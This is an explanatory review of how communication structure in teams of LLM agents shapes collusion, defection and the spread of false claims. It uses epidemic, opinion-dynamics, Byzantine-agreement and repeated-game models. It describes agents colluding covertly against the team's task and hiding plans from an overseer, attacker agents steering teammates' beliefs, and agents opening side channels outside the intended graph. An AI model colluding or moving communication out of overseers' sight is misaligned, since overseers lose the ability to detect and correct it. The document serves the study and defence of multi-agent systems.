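# How communication structure affects collusion, defection and error cascades in teams of LLM agents

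## Agent teams, their communication graphs and three ways they fail

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result, and repeats this until it determines that the task is finished. An agent team (researchers usually write "multi-agent system") is a group of agents that work on the same task and send each other messages.

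Companies build teams mainly for capacity. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each agent in a team has its own window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that divides a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On the company's internal test, that team beat a single agent running the same 2025 model as the lead agent by 90.2%. Extra agents can also hurt performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that results ranged from an 80.8% gain over a single agent on a financial task to a 70.0% loss on a planning task.

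Whoever builds a team of agents must decide who may message whom. That choice may affect how often agents conspire against their task, break an arrangement that would have benefited the group, or pass on each other's mistakes. It may also affect how easily these problems can be caught by an overseer, the person or system responsible for noticing and stopping misconduct in the team.

### How one agent's output becomes another's input

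When agent A sends agent B a message, software copies the text into B's context window. B's model then generates its next output from everything in that window, including its instructions, its own earlier work and A's message. The software can be as simple as that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where each agent's mailbox is a file on disk (*Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*). Claude Code labels the message as coming from another Claude session and not from the user, which affects how much authority the message carries but doesn't indicate whether it is true.

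*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi et al., 2026) gives the example of a hiring pipeline. A résumé-screening agent sends its verdict and reasons to an HR assistant and a hiring manager, who then trade answers. The manager's last answer is the decision. The assistant and the manager can still see the candidate's file, but they see it alongside another agent's conclusion.

### Six graphs for ten agents

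*Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) defines a graph as a way of specifying relationships among a collection of items. The items are called nodes and the relationships are called edges. In a communication graph, each node is an agent and each edge is a permitted message path. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, and a hub is a node with a far higher degree than the others. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of edges a message must cross to get from one to the other. "Longest path" below means the greatest distance between any two agents in the team.

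Ten agents, numbered 1 to 10, can be connected as a star, a ring or a chain. In a star, agent 1 is the hub and exchanges messages with each of the other nine, the leaves, which cannot message each other directly. Anthropic's research system is roughly a star, with one extra agent at the end that adds citations. In a ring, each agent exchanges messages with its two neighbours, so a message to the agent opposite takes five steps. In a chain, agent 1 passes its output to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and so on to agent 10.

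A hierarchy is a tree. Agent 1 is the root, agents 2, 3 and 4 are managers who report to it, and each manager supervises two of the six workers. In a fully connected group, every agent can message every other agent. A shared board is a store that all ten agents can read and write, such as a task list or a message pool.

| Structure | Edges | Longest path | Degree |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Star | 9 | 2 | hub 9, leaves 1 |
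| Ring | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Chain | 9 | 9 | 2, ends 1 |
| Hierarchy | 9 | 4 | root 3, managers 3, workers 1 |
| Fully connected group | 45 | 1 | 9 |
| Shared board | 10 (agent to board) | 2 (write, then read) | agents 1, board 10 |

The star, the chain and the hierarchy each connect ten agents with nine edges, the fewest possible, but their longest paths are 2, 9 and 4 edges. The number of edges is therefore a poor guide to how far a message has to travel. Distance matters because agents usually rewrite messages instead of forwarding them unchanged, and at each step an agent may reword a claim, drop its caveats or object to it.

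Degree can also be misleading. In the hierarchy, the root and each manager have degree 3, but of the 36 pairs of agents that exclude the root, 27 can reach each other only through it. The other nine pairs are within single branches, each made up of a manager and its two workers, and can communicate without going through the root. In the star, all 36 pairs that exclude the hub depend on it.

Drawn as a graph, the team is a star with the board as its hub. Because the board, unlike an agent, cannot withhold, reword or question messages, all ten agents in practice read each other as directly as in the fully connected group. Fully connected teams can differ in whether two agents can communicate privately. In the ones that Chataigner and colleagues test, every agent sees every other agent's answer. In a Claude Code team, which is also fully connected, an agent addresses one named teammate at a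 time, so two agents can exchange messages that the other eight do not read.

Edges can have a direction. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) draws an edge from one agent to another when the second observes the first's output. Most of the links above run both ways, and each counts as one edge. The chain runs one way, so agent 1 can influence agent 10 in nine steps, but not the reverse.

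The name of a software framework is not enough to identify a team's communication graph. *ST-EVO* (2026) lists MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks for teams of coding agents, as chains and the framework AutoGen as a star, but also cites AutoGen as an example of a graph of any shape.

### The intended graph and the actual graph

The intended graph shows the communication paths that designers mean to allow. The actual graph, made up of the paths agents use, can have more or fewer edges.

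A team's communication graph can gain edges without the user noticing. In Claude Code, subagents ordinarily report to the lead, so a lead with nine subagents forms a star with nine edges. If the user has switched on the agent-teams feature, which is experimental and off by default, any subagent that the lead names starts as a teammate instead, and Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation. Teammates can all message each other, so if the lead names all nine, the graph has 45 edges, while the user may still picture nine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a far more drastic case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents came to share a message board although their intended graph had no edges. A side channel is a message path that is open to some agents but invisible to the rest of the team or to the overseer.

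Conversely, a message on a permitted path may have no effect. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which a team communicating through a shared message pool was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked the team to support interrupted transfers and check for incomplete files. The tester could read the request but wrote tests for an unrelated square function, and the next review accepted those tests.

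Researchers can reconstruct the actual graph after the fact. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds it from logs of which messages went into which agent's context, so the graph omits any side channel that the logs don't record.

### Speaking order, decision rule and what the overseer can read

Chataigner and colleagues describe a team by its graph, the schedule on which its agents speak, and the rule that turns their answers into one decision. People often conflate these. In their star graph, the hub answers first, the leaves answer after seeing the hub's answer, and the hub then decides. If the leaves went first, the graph would be the same, but each leaf would answer before seeing any other agent's answer.

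"Chain" is the most confusing term here because some researchers use it to mean a speaking order. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), each agent in the chain sees the answers of all earlier agents, and in *COOP²* (2026), each speaker broadcasts to all later ones. With ten agents, this gives 45 one-way edges, one for every pair. Such a chain is closer to a fully connected group taking turns than to a line in which each agent hears only one neighbour, so results about one kind of chain may not hold for the other.

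The decision rule matters just as much. Suppose three of ten agents adopt an error. A majority vote would reject it, but if one of the three is the team's designated decider, the error becomes the team's answer. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses the same plurality vote for all five structures it compares, including one with no communication. Chataigner and colleagues use a vote for their fully connected team and a designated agent for their star, chain and ring, so a difference between the fully connected team's final decisions and the others' could come from the graph or from the decision rule. They also record how individual agents change their answers before any vote, which helps to separate the two effects.

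The graph doesn't determine what the overseer can read either, since each of the following arrangements could be used with any of the six graphs. For its research product, Anthropic monitors the structure of the agents' interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of conversations. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some agents a "secret" channel that is hidden only from their teammates, and the researchers record all of it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each message before delivery and can block it.

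The agents also may not know the graph they are in. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran each structure once with agents who knew whose messages they could see and once with the same filter applied without the agents' knowledge.

### Collusion, defection and error cascades

Covert coordination is when agents act together in a way their designers did not intend and are not told about. It becomes collusion when some of the agents, called a coalition, use it to pursue another goal at the expense of the team's assigned one. For example, two night guards are colluding if they agree to sign each other's patrol sheets and take turns sleeping.

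Nakamura and colleagues make the damage measurable. Let F be the score the designers want the team to maximise. Compare the score when everybody works honestly with the score when a coalition S of at least two agents makes its own choices and the others carry on as before. The coalition is "Δ-collusive" if the loss reaches a chosen size Δ:

F(honest choices of all) − F(choices of S, usual choices of the rest) ≥ Δ

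Two agents who are merely bad at their jobs could also satisfy the inequality, so it matters that Nakamura and colleagues examine the agents' conversations as well as their actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" a little differently, to mean cooperation in settings where it is unwanted, such as markets. In both senses, colluding agents do cooperate, but with the wrong partners or for the wrong purpose.

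An agent defects when it breaks a cooperative arrangement that would benefit the group. For example, flatmates agree on a cleaning rota and one of them stops cleaning. El Mir and colleagues study defection with the Stag Hunt, a game in which each of four players chooses to hunt a stag with the others or a hare alone. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. A player who chooses the hare gets 3 points whatever the others do. A player who chooses the stag when anyone else chooses the hare gets nothing.

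A player who trusts the other three to hunt the stag has no reason to defect here, since the stag is worth 10 and the hare 3. The stag is the better bet only if the chance that all three will join exceeds 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to join. Messages can shift a player's estimate of that chance, but the graph determines whose messages the player receives. In a four-player star, a leaf hears the hub's promise but has to guess what the other two leaves will do. Cooperation is harder to sustain in the cleaning rota because the defector gains even when everyone else keeps to the agreement, so reassurance does not remove the temptation.

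An error cascade starts when one agent makes a false or biased statement that others adopt and pass on. For example, someone in an office mistypes the date of a meeting, a colleague forwards it, and a third person books train tickets for that date. Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on the claim. By that test, the person who booked the tickets has adopted the wrong date, even without repeating it. Xie and colleagues then average the probability that each agent has adopted the claim at a given round. If that average stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds, they call this false consensus.

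An error cascade can happen even when every agent is honest, diligent and loyal to the task. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals, but they note that some risks come from agents' general incompetence or vulnerability instead, and they list error propagation among the effects of networks. Collusion, by contrast, requires a shared purpose and coalition members who keep their commitments to each other, and defection is a failure to keep such commitments.

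These failures can occur together. An agent that promises to hunt the stag and then takes the hare has defected and also given a false belief to everyone who heard the promise. A coalition may deliberately start a cascade by convincing the rest of the team that something false is true.

Because the failures differ in this way, a change to the graph can reduce one and worsen another. Suppose the designers of the ten-agent hierarchy add an edge between two workers in different branches. Those workers can now reassure each other about a shared arrangement, which should discourage defection, but they can also collude without going through the root. They can pass each other wrong figures or catch each other's errors. We can't tell from the definitions which of these effects is largest.

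### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models treat each agent as a node that follows a fixed rule, such as adopting a neighbour's claim with a certain probability. They give exact answers for graphs of any size, but the accuracy of those answers depends on how well the rule describes real agents. Controlled experiments use real language models and vary the communication structure while holding much else fixed, but the teams are small. Chataigner and colleagues tested teams of five copies of one model, and El Mir and colleagues mostly used four players.

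In the incidents of 2026, hundreds of agents found their own ways to communicate while doing something else, which laboratory studies lack. But nobody reran the same week with a different graph, so the incidents can show what is possible but not how much the structure contributed. Studies of human groups have a much longer record on who talks to whom, but it is an open question how far their findings apply to copies of one model. Tests of safeguards come closest to what an overseer needs to know because they measure whether a particular check catches or stops a failure, at least for the failures the testers thought to stage.

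## Mathematical models of how errors and opinions spread

Mathematical models of spread differ mainly in what it takes for an agent to adopt a neighbour's claim. Under one rule, a single message can be enough. Under a second, an agent adopts the claim only when at least two neighbours agree on it. Under a third, an agent moves its belief part of the way towards the average of what it hears. The ten-agent star looks fairly risky under the first rule and safe under the second. Under the third, it is worse than any of the other structures if the hub spreads the falsehood.

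### When one exposure is enough

In a simple contagion, an agent can pick up a claim from contact with just one other agent that holds it. Suppose that in each round an agent that holds a false claim passes it along each of its edges with probability β and drops it with probability δ, perhaps because it checks a source. An agent that has dropped the claim can pick it up again.

Xie and colleagues, who use this model for LLM teams, show that while few agents hold the claim, its expected reach multiplies each round by roughly

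1 − δ + βλ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. The error fades if the factor is below 1, which happens exactly when β/δ, the ratio of passing-on to correction, is below 1/λ. Epidemiologists call 1/λ the epidemic threshold. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines the threshold as the point below which an outbreak dies out exponentially and above which it persists and can spread across the network.

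λ measures how fast the number of possible routes for a claim through the graph grows as the routes get longer. The count includes routes that double back, and in the long run it grows by a factor of λ with each added step. In the ring, every agent has two neighbours, so the number of routes doubles with each step and λ is 2. In the fully connected group, where every agent has nine neighbours, λ is 9.

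In the star, a route can go from the hub to any of nine leaves, but from a leaf it can only return to the hub. Two steps therefore multiply the number of routes by nine, an average of √9 = 3 per step. In the hierarchy, two steps from a manager always end at a manager. Three of these two-step routes go through the root, one to each of the three managers, and two go to the manager's own workers and back. Two steps therefore multiply the number of routes by five, so λ is √5, or about 2.24.

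| Structure | λ | Threshold 1/λ | Early growth per round if β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | × 0.70 |
| Hierarchy | 2.24 | 0.45 | × 0.72 |
| Star | 3 | 0.33 | × 0.80 |
| Fully connected group | 9 | 0.11 | × 1.40 |

With these illustrative rates, the same error fades in three of the teams and grows by 40% a round at first in the fourth. A shared board counts as fully connected if every agent reads every post.

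In a one-way chain, no route returns to an agent it has left, so λ is 0 and any error must eventually die out as long as agents correct themselves at all. But the error can pass through all ten agents first, and the tenth agent's output may be the team's answer. An error can therefore still do harm when λ is low, even though it won't keep circulating.

A hub raises λ by less than its degree suggests. As *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains, λ cannot exceed the largest degree in the graph, but in the star it is only 3, while the hub's degree is 9, because the hub's neighbours have no other links. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, proved that the threshold depends on no feature of the graph except λ in all the standard virus models, including those in which recovery brings immunity. They also warn that protecting only the best-connected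 nodes can miss nodes that have few links but connect separate groups.

If one agent in the hierarchy checks every claim at its source and never adopts a false one, errors cannot spread through it, so we can model its effect by removing it from the graph. Giving this role to a manager lowers λ from 2.24 to 2, while giving it to the root lowers λ to 1.41, even though both have three edges.

The threshold also does not depend on where an error starts. Xie and colleagues show that an agent's ability to set off early growth is proportional to its entry in the eigenvector for λ, a list with one number per agent. In the star, the hub's entry is three times a leaf's. In the hierarchy, the entries for the root, a manager and a worker are in the ratio 3 : 2.24 : 1.

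These results rest on an approximation that treats agents' states as independent. In practice, an agent that holds a claim probably got it from a neighbour, and it cannot convert that neighbour by passing the claim back. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that the exact threshold is never lower than 1/λ. A ratio below 1/λ is therefore safe, and a ratio a little above it may be safe too, particularly in the star, where the approximation is less accurate. Van Mieghem also points out that an infection in a finite network always disappears eventually, so "persists" here means "lasts a long time". If agents that have corrected a claim never readopt it, the spread is no larger than in the model, and usually smaller.

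A more serious problem for designers is that LLM agents may rarely correct errors. When Xie and colleagues fitted their preferred version of the model to real teams, they got a transmission rate β between 0.37 and 0.92 and a correction rate δ between 0 and 0.025. Even the lowest ratio of β to δ was about 15, some thirty times the ring's threshold. If those rates are typical, switching from a fully connected group to a ring would slow an error but not make it fade. To get below the threshold, designers would have to raise the correction rate.

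### When two neighbours must agree

Some claims are too surprising to accept from one source. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls a contagion complex if an individual needs contact with at least two active sources before adopting. Repeated contact with one source is not enough. In a simple contagion, if each hearing persuades with probability P, the chance of being persuaded after E hearings is 1 − (1 − P)^E, so a single neighbour who keeps repeating a claim will probably succeed eventually.

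Centola and Macy give credibility as one reason people may need to hear a story from several others before believing it, since the story is then less likely to be one person's invention. They were writing about urban legends, strikes and new technologies, but an agent instructed to seek a second opinion before accepting a claim would follow much the same rule.

In a star, that rule prevents the hub from converting any leaf, because a leaf has no other neighbour and so can't hear the claim from two agents. Two wrong leaves can convert the hub, but the error stops there, with three of the ten agents wrong. Under simple contagion, a wrong hub is the worst possible start because it exposes the other nine agents at once.

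The ring is also safe, but for a slightly different reason. Each agent has two neighbours and adopts an error only if both are wrong. Two wrong agents with one agent between them will convert that agent, but the error then spreads no further. Centola and Macy explain this by the width of a bridge, meaning the number of edges that join one neighbourhood to the next. On a ring where each agent has *z* neighbours, the width is at most *z*(*z* + 2)/8, and a claim that requires *a* sources can pass only if the width is at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2. Here *z* and *a* are both 2, so the bridge is one edge wide and the claim needs a width of three.

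Suppose the designers also link each agent in the ring to the agents two places away on either side, so that z = 4. The bridge is now three edges wide. Two adjacent wrong agents convert the agents on either side of them, and within four rounds all ten are wrong. In the fully connected group this takes one round, because everyone hears both wrong agents immediately.

The rule agents use to adopt a claim matters as much as the graph. Centola and Macy distinguish thresholds set as a number of neighbours who hold the claim from thresholds set as a fraction, where neighbours who don't hold it count against adoption. If agents adopt a claim when at least half of their neighbours hold it, a wrong hub in a star converts every leaf, because the hub is each leaf's only neighbour. In a fully connected group of ten, one wrong agent is only a ninth of each other agent's neighbours, so it takes five wrong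 agents to convert the rest.

| Structure | Final number wrong if two wrong neighbours suffice (two agents wrong at the start) | Final number wrong if half of neighbours suffice (one agent wrong at the start) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One-way chain | 2 | 10 |
| Ring | 3 | 10 |
| Hierarchy | 3 | 3 |
| Star | 3 | 10 |
| Ring with z = 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Fully connected group | 10 | 1 |

In the table, the first wrong agents are wherever they do the most damage, and no agent that becomes wrong changes back. The hierarchy has a value of three in both columns, but the columns rank the other structures in almost opposite orders. Whether a sparse graph limits the spread of errors therefore depends on how agents weigh agreement against dissent.

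Real agents are unlikely to apply these strict thresholds consistently. Centola and Macy concluded that a few long-distance links, which speed up simple contagion, do little for complex contagion and can even break the local bridges it depends on. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that such links do speed up complex contagion when adoption involves a little randomness. By the same reasoning, a star can still be infected, though slowly, if its leaves occasionally accept a claim from the hub alone.

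### When agents average what they hear

Beliefs often come in degrees, and an agent may hedge instead of switching. The standard model of this is Friedkin and Johnsen's, which they set out in *Social influence and opinions* (1990) to describe how people influence each other. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, adapt it to LLM teams. Agent i updates its belief once per round:

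bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

- bᵢ(t) is the agent's belief in round t. For a single false claim, 0 means certain that it is false and 1 means certain that it is true.
- sᵢ is its prior, the belief it would hold without any discussion.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to that prior.
- αᵢ is its inertia, the share of the remaining weight that it gives to its own latest belief.
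- wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention to others that goes to neighbour j. These shares add up to 1, and an agent with no edge to i gets a share of 0.

For a worked example, take a team of five. One agent is an attacker that always holds the false claim with certainty, so its belief is fixed at 1. The other four are honest and start out certain that the claim is false, so their priors are 0. They give a weight of 0.2 to the prior and split the other 0.8 equally between their neighbours, with no inertia. An honest agent's belief is then simply 0.8 times the average belief of its neighbours. Where the team settles depends on the graph:

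- If the attacker is the hub of a star, each leaf hears nobody else and settles at 0.8 × 1 = **0.80**.
- In a fully connected group, each honest agent hears the attacker and three honest agents. If x is the honest agents' shared belief, x = 0.8 × (1 + 3x)/4, which gives **0.50**.
- In a ring, the attacker's two neighbours settle at about 0.55 and the two agents beyond them at about 0.36, for a mean of **0.45**.
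- If the attacker is a leaf of a star, the honest hub hears it alongside three honest leaves and settles at about 0.38. The honest leaves, who hear only the hub, settle at about 0.31. The mean is **0.33**.

The star is therefore the most vulnerable of these structures when its hub is compromised and the least vulnerable when a leaf is, with the fully connected group in between. Abedini and colleagues prove that this ordering holds for any team of three or more agents whose honest members are partly but not wholly open to influence, as long as the attacker receives the same attention in each structure.

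With ten agents and the same weights, a hub attacker still brings every leaf to 0.80, because the additional leaves don't receive messages from one another. In the other arrangements, the extra honest agents dilute the attacker's influence. The mean belief among honest agents falls to 0.31 in the fully connected group, 0.22 in the ring and 0.17 in the star with an attacking leaf. In the ring, belief roughly halves with each step away from the attacker. In the hierarchy, the mean is 0.40 if the attacker is the root, 0.31 if it is a manager and 0.13 if it is a worker.

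The dilution depends on agents dividing their attention equally, and a persuasive attacker may draw more than an equal share. Abedini and colleagues count an attacker as having taken over when its prior accounts for more than half of the team's average final belief, including the attacker's own. With the ten-agent team and the weights above, an attacker in the fully connected group needs just over 20% of each colleague's attention to take over, compared with an equal share of 11%. An attacking leaf needs about 43% of the hub's attention. An attacking hub needs no extra attention, since the leaves have nobody else to listen to.

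If honest agents give their priors no weight, one attacker that never changes its opinion eventually converts everyone it can reach in any connected graph, and the graph affects only how long that takes. Giving their priors a lot of weight protects them from the attacker, but it also keeps an honest colleague with a good argument from persuading them.

The fully connected group was by far the worst structure under simple contagion but is middling in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, because the two models differ in how an agent's other messages affect the influence of each one. In simple contagion, an agent with nine neighbours has nine chances to catch an error, and correct neighbours don't protect it. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours, so each correct neighbour reduces the influence of the wrong one. An LLM agent with nine messages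 in its context window could behave either way, or somewhere in between.

### Why agreement despite liars needs many paths

Computer scientists studied a related problem decades before LLM agents, and their answer favours dense graphs. They wanted a group of processors to agree on a value even in the worst case, where faulty processors alter messages, block them or send different versions to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease called this *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), after a story about loyal generals who have to agree on a plan although some of their colleagues are traitors. Below, "liar" means an agent that misbehaves in this way.

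Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, showed that the honest members of a network with f liars can always agree if and only if the network has more than 3f members and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. The second condition requires at least 2f + 1 paths between any two members, with no member in between shared by two paths.

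The proof in Dolev's earlier conference paper, *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981), shows why 2f + 1 paths are needed. An honest sender sends one copy of its message along each of 2f + 1 separate paths. A liar can spoil only the copy that passes through it, so if there are f liars, at least f + 1 copies arrive intact. The recipient accepts whatever value arrives in f + 1 copies. With only 2f paths, the true and false copies could tie.

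The ten-agent ring shows how such a tie arises. A message from agent 1 to agent 6 can go round either way. If agent 3 is a liar, agent 6 receives one version from agent 5 and another from agent 7, and cannot tell which is genuine. The star, the chain and the hierarchy do even worse, because many pairs of agents have only one path between them. None of these four graphs can guarantee agreement with even one liar. The fully connected group can tolerate three liars, the most that any team of ten can.

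Graphs between these extremes deserve more attention. If each agent in the ring also has an edge to the agent directly opposite, every agent has three neighbours and any two agents are connected by three separate paths. The team can then tolerate one liar with 15 edges, instead of the 45 in a complete graph. A star can't tolerate any liars, yet its λ is also 3, so by the measure of simple contagion this team is no more prone to spreading errors than a star.

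Dolev's guarantee is that honest agents settle on the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this value is the one it sent. It does not ensure that the value is true. If agent 1 honestly believes that a meeting is on the 14th when it is on the 15th, the extra paths deliver the wrong date to everyone unchanged. The epidemic models describe how that kind of mistake spreads. The two theories can lead to opposite choices of graph without contradicting each other, because extra paths help agents catch a relay that distorts messages but also help an honest mistake spread.

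### When one graph can be both reliable and resistant

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) account for both the benefit and the drawback of extra edges in one calculation. They ask when a graph can give each agent enough independent opinions to be accurate without letting a stray error multiply.

Each agent has a private signal, an answer that is correct with probability p, and receives one more signal from each neighbour. It then takes the majority answer, breaking ties at random. Because the signals are independent, having more neighbours improves accuracy, and each target accuracy requires a minimum number of neighbours, k*.

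To model the cost, Niu and colleagues follow one false claim through four states. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without repeating it, may be asserting it, or may have explicitly rejected it. Let τ be the total exposure that an asserting agent sends along one edge before somebody corrects it, and let q be the chance that exposure leads to adoption. An early error then multiplies by a factor of

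R = qτλ

and it fades if R is below 1. This is the epidemic threshold again, with qτ in place of β/δ. Since λ is at least as large as the smallest degree in the graph, any graph that meets the accuracy target has R of at least qτk*. If that number is 1 or more, no graph will do. Otherwise the best choice is a regular graph, one in which every agent has the same number of neighbours k, and the workable range is

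k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

Suppose each member of the ten-agent team is right 80% of the time on its own and the designers want 90%. One neighbour doesn't help, because a disagreement leads to a coin toss, so the star's leaves stay at 80%. In the ring, each agent has two neighbours and reaches 89.6%, just short of the target. A third neighbour adds nothing because votes can tie, but a fourth raises accuracy to 94.2%, so k* is 4. If qτ is 0.15, teams with four, five or six neighbours per agent meet both conditions. If qτ is 0.3, the upper limit drops to 3.3 and no graph meets both.

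Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are right 65% of the time, a 90% accuracy target and τ of 0.12. Each agent then needs 16 neighbours. If agents adopt one in six of the false claims they are exposed to, every graph resists the spread of errors. If they adopt one in three, λ has to stay below 25 for the graph to resist spread. If they adopt two in three, errors grow on every graph that meets the accuracy target.

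The upper limit depends on an assumption about how agents divide their influence. If an agent's total influence is fixed, so that each additional recipient reduces the influence on the others, then R is the same for every graph, and adding edges doesn't make an early error more likely to spread widely. This is a reason to report how messages are allocated alongside the graph, as Niu and colleagues recommend. Software that copies a full message into nine context windows seems closer to fixed influence per edge. However, Xie and colleagues' fitted β was lower for fully connected teams (0.37) than for stars (0.67), as expected if each message gets less of the reader's attention when there are more messages, although the fully connected teams also ran on different software.

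Neither condition is a sharp threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a claim among 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them came to assert it. When the chance of adoption was one in three and influence per edge was fixed, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours (R = 0.64) and 19.6% with 30 neighbours (R = 1.20). An error can therefore reach seven agents even when R is below 1, and most errors fell short of seven when R was 1.20. R is more useful to designers for comparing graphs than for guaranteeing that any one of them will contain an error.

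The ring with z = 4 is a useful test case because it meets several of these requirements in a ten-agent team. Each agent has the four neighbours needed to meet the accuracy target, λ is 4, so R stays below 1 if qτ is under 0.25, and the four separate paths are enough to handle one liar. But if agents believe whatever two neighbours agree on, two adjacent agents making the same mistake are enough to spread it to the whole team.

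### Assumptions that LLM agents may break

The assumption most likely to fail is that agents reach their views independently. Niu and colleagues' majority vote improves accuracy only because agents make different mistakes. If ten copies of one model all misread a document in the same way, each copy may see the other nine confirm the misreading, and the vote is no more accurate than a single agent. Complex contagion has the same weakness. Agreement between two neighbours is good evidence only if they reached their views separately, rather than inheriting the claim from the same upstream agent or the same training data. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors would change their accuracy curve. The costs in their calculation would remain, so correlation narrows the workable range and may eliminate it.

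The content of a claim also matters, but the models mostly leave it out. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had groups of 20 agents debate topics such as bitcoin and veganism. They compared the results with the DeGroot model, which is essentially the Friedkin–Johnsen model without the pull of a prior. It predicts that a group will settle on an average of its starting opinions, weighted by each agent's centrality. The agents tended to converge, but the model correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The outcome depended mainly on the topic, with groups drifting against bitcoin and in favour of veganism. The communication graph did predict how quickly disagreement shrank.

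A prior can account for some of this. Friedkin and Johnsen's theory traditionally treats the prior as the agent's opening opinion, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the two can differ. An agent told to argue for bitcoin may keep returning to a scepticism it learned in training. This could be why Abedini and colleagues found that the model accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in LLM agents' stated beliefs. That fit is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because they estimated the agents' stubbornness and attention from the same conversations. When they fitted only the early rounds and predicted the last three, the range was 77% to 97%, though beliefs had often settled by then. If priors matter this much, then whatever the communication graph, a team of identical agents is best protected against falsehoods its model already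 tends to reject and badly exposed to those it would accept.

Most of these models also assume that agents' habits stay constant. Xie and colleagues argue that a false claim becomes harder to remove as a project goes on, because later work builds on it. For example, a program written around the wrong file format gives each new agent another reason to accept that format. A single correction rate δ, fitted to a whole run, cannot represent this change. If they are right, early correction is more valuable than the epidemic threshold implies, and structures in which an error reaches many agents in the first round or two, such as a star with a mistaken hub, are riskier.

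Finally, Dolev's proof requires honest relays to pass on messages unaltered and to record the route each message took. LLM agents that summarise and rephrase messages do neither by default. An honest agent that drops a caveat counts as faulty under the proof, so if most agents do this occasionally, the number of faulty agents could exceed a third of the team even if none of them lies. Designers can avoid this problem by having software, instead of the agents, copy and label the original messages. Sending messages along separate paths then works at least for detecting tampering.

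## Mathematical models of which structure a colluding group needs

Colluders must agree on a plan, hold one another to it and hide it from the overseer, whereas an error can spread by accident. Economists and mathematicians have modelled each of these tasks, usually to study price-fixing cartels, terrorist cells or corrupt supervisors. A communication structure that makes one task easier often makes another harder.

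### Reaching a plan

Two agents who share an edge can plan between themselves, but otherwise they must communicate through another agent, who may report the plan. For two agents picked at random from the ten, the chance of sharing an edge is 100% in the fully connected group, 22% in the ring, and 20% in the star and the hierarchy. For three random agents, the chance that they can all communicate without an outsider is 100% in the fully connected group, 30% in the star, 10% in the hierarchy and 8% in the ring. The star's figure is higher than the ring's and the hierarchy's because any trio that includes the hub can talk freely. Any coalition that excludes the hub must communicate through it, so an honest hub that reads what it relays is an obstacle to every coalition.

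How much this obstructs colluders depends on whether they need to communicate. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) studies players who each get their own imperfect information about what the others did. Without messages, these players can't do much better than players who interact only once, and how much better depends on their patience and the quality of their information. With free, non-binding messages, they can come close to full cooperation.

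### Keeping members to the deal

Colluders can't enforce their agreement in court, so they rely on the prospect of future cooperation to deter cheating. A member who cheats gains now but loses the others' cooperation later. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. It can also represent the probability of another round, in which case the arrangement lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

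Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, models a group in which each player sees exactly what its neighbours do, but not what anyone else does. In every round, each player chooses how much to contribute, which benefits the others but lowers its own payoff. On a fixed graph, the players get the most cooperation from grim trigger, a rule under which each player contributes the agreed amount until it sees someone contribute less, then stops for good. Players don't need to send messages, because a defector's neighbours stop contributing, their neighbours see that and stop too, and news of the defection spreads one edge per round.

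If everyone benefits from everyone else's contributions, the most that the group can get out of player i is

xᵢ = Σⱼ δ^d(i,j) f(xⱼ)

where d(i,j) is the distance between i and j, and f(xⱼ) is what i gains from j's contribution. A distant partner adds less because its punishment arrives later. It follows that an extra edge anywhere in a connected group raises the contribution that every member will make. Wolitzky (2014) later found that the proof needs a further assumption when some players don't benefit from others' contributions, but this case is unaffected.

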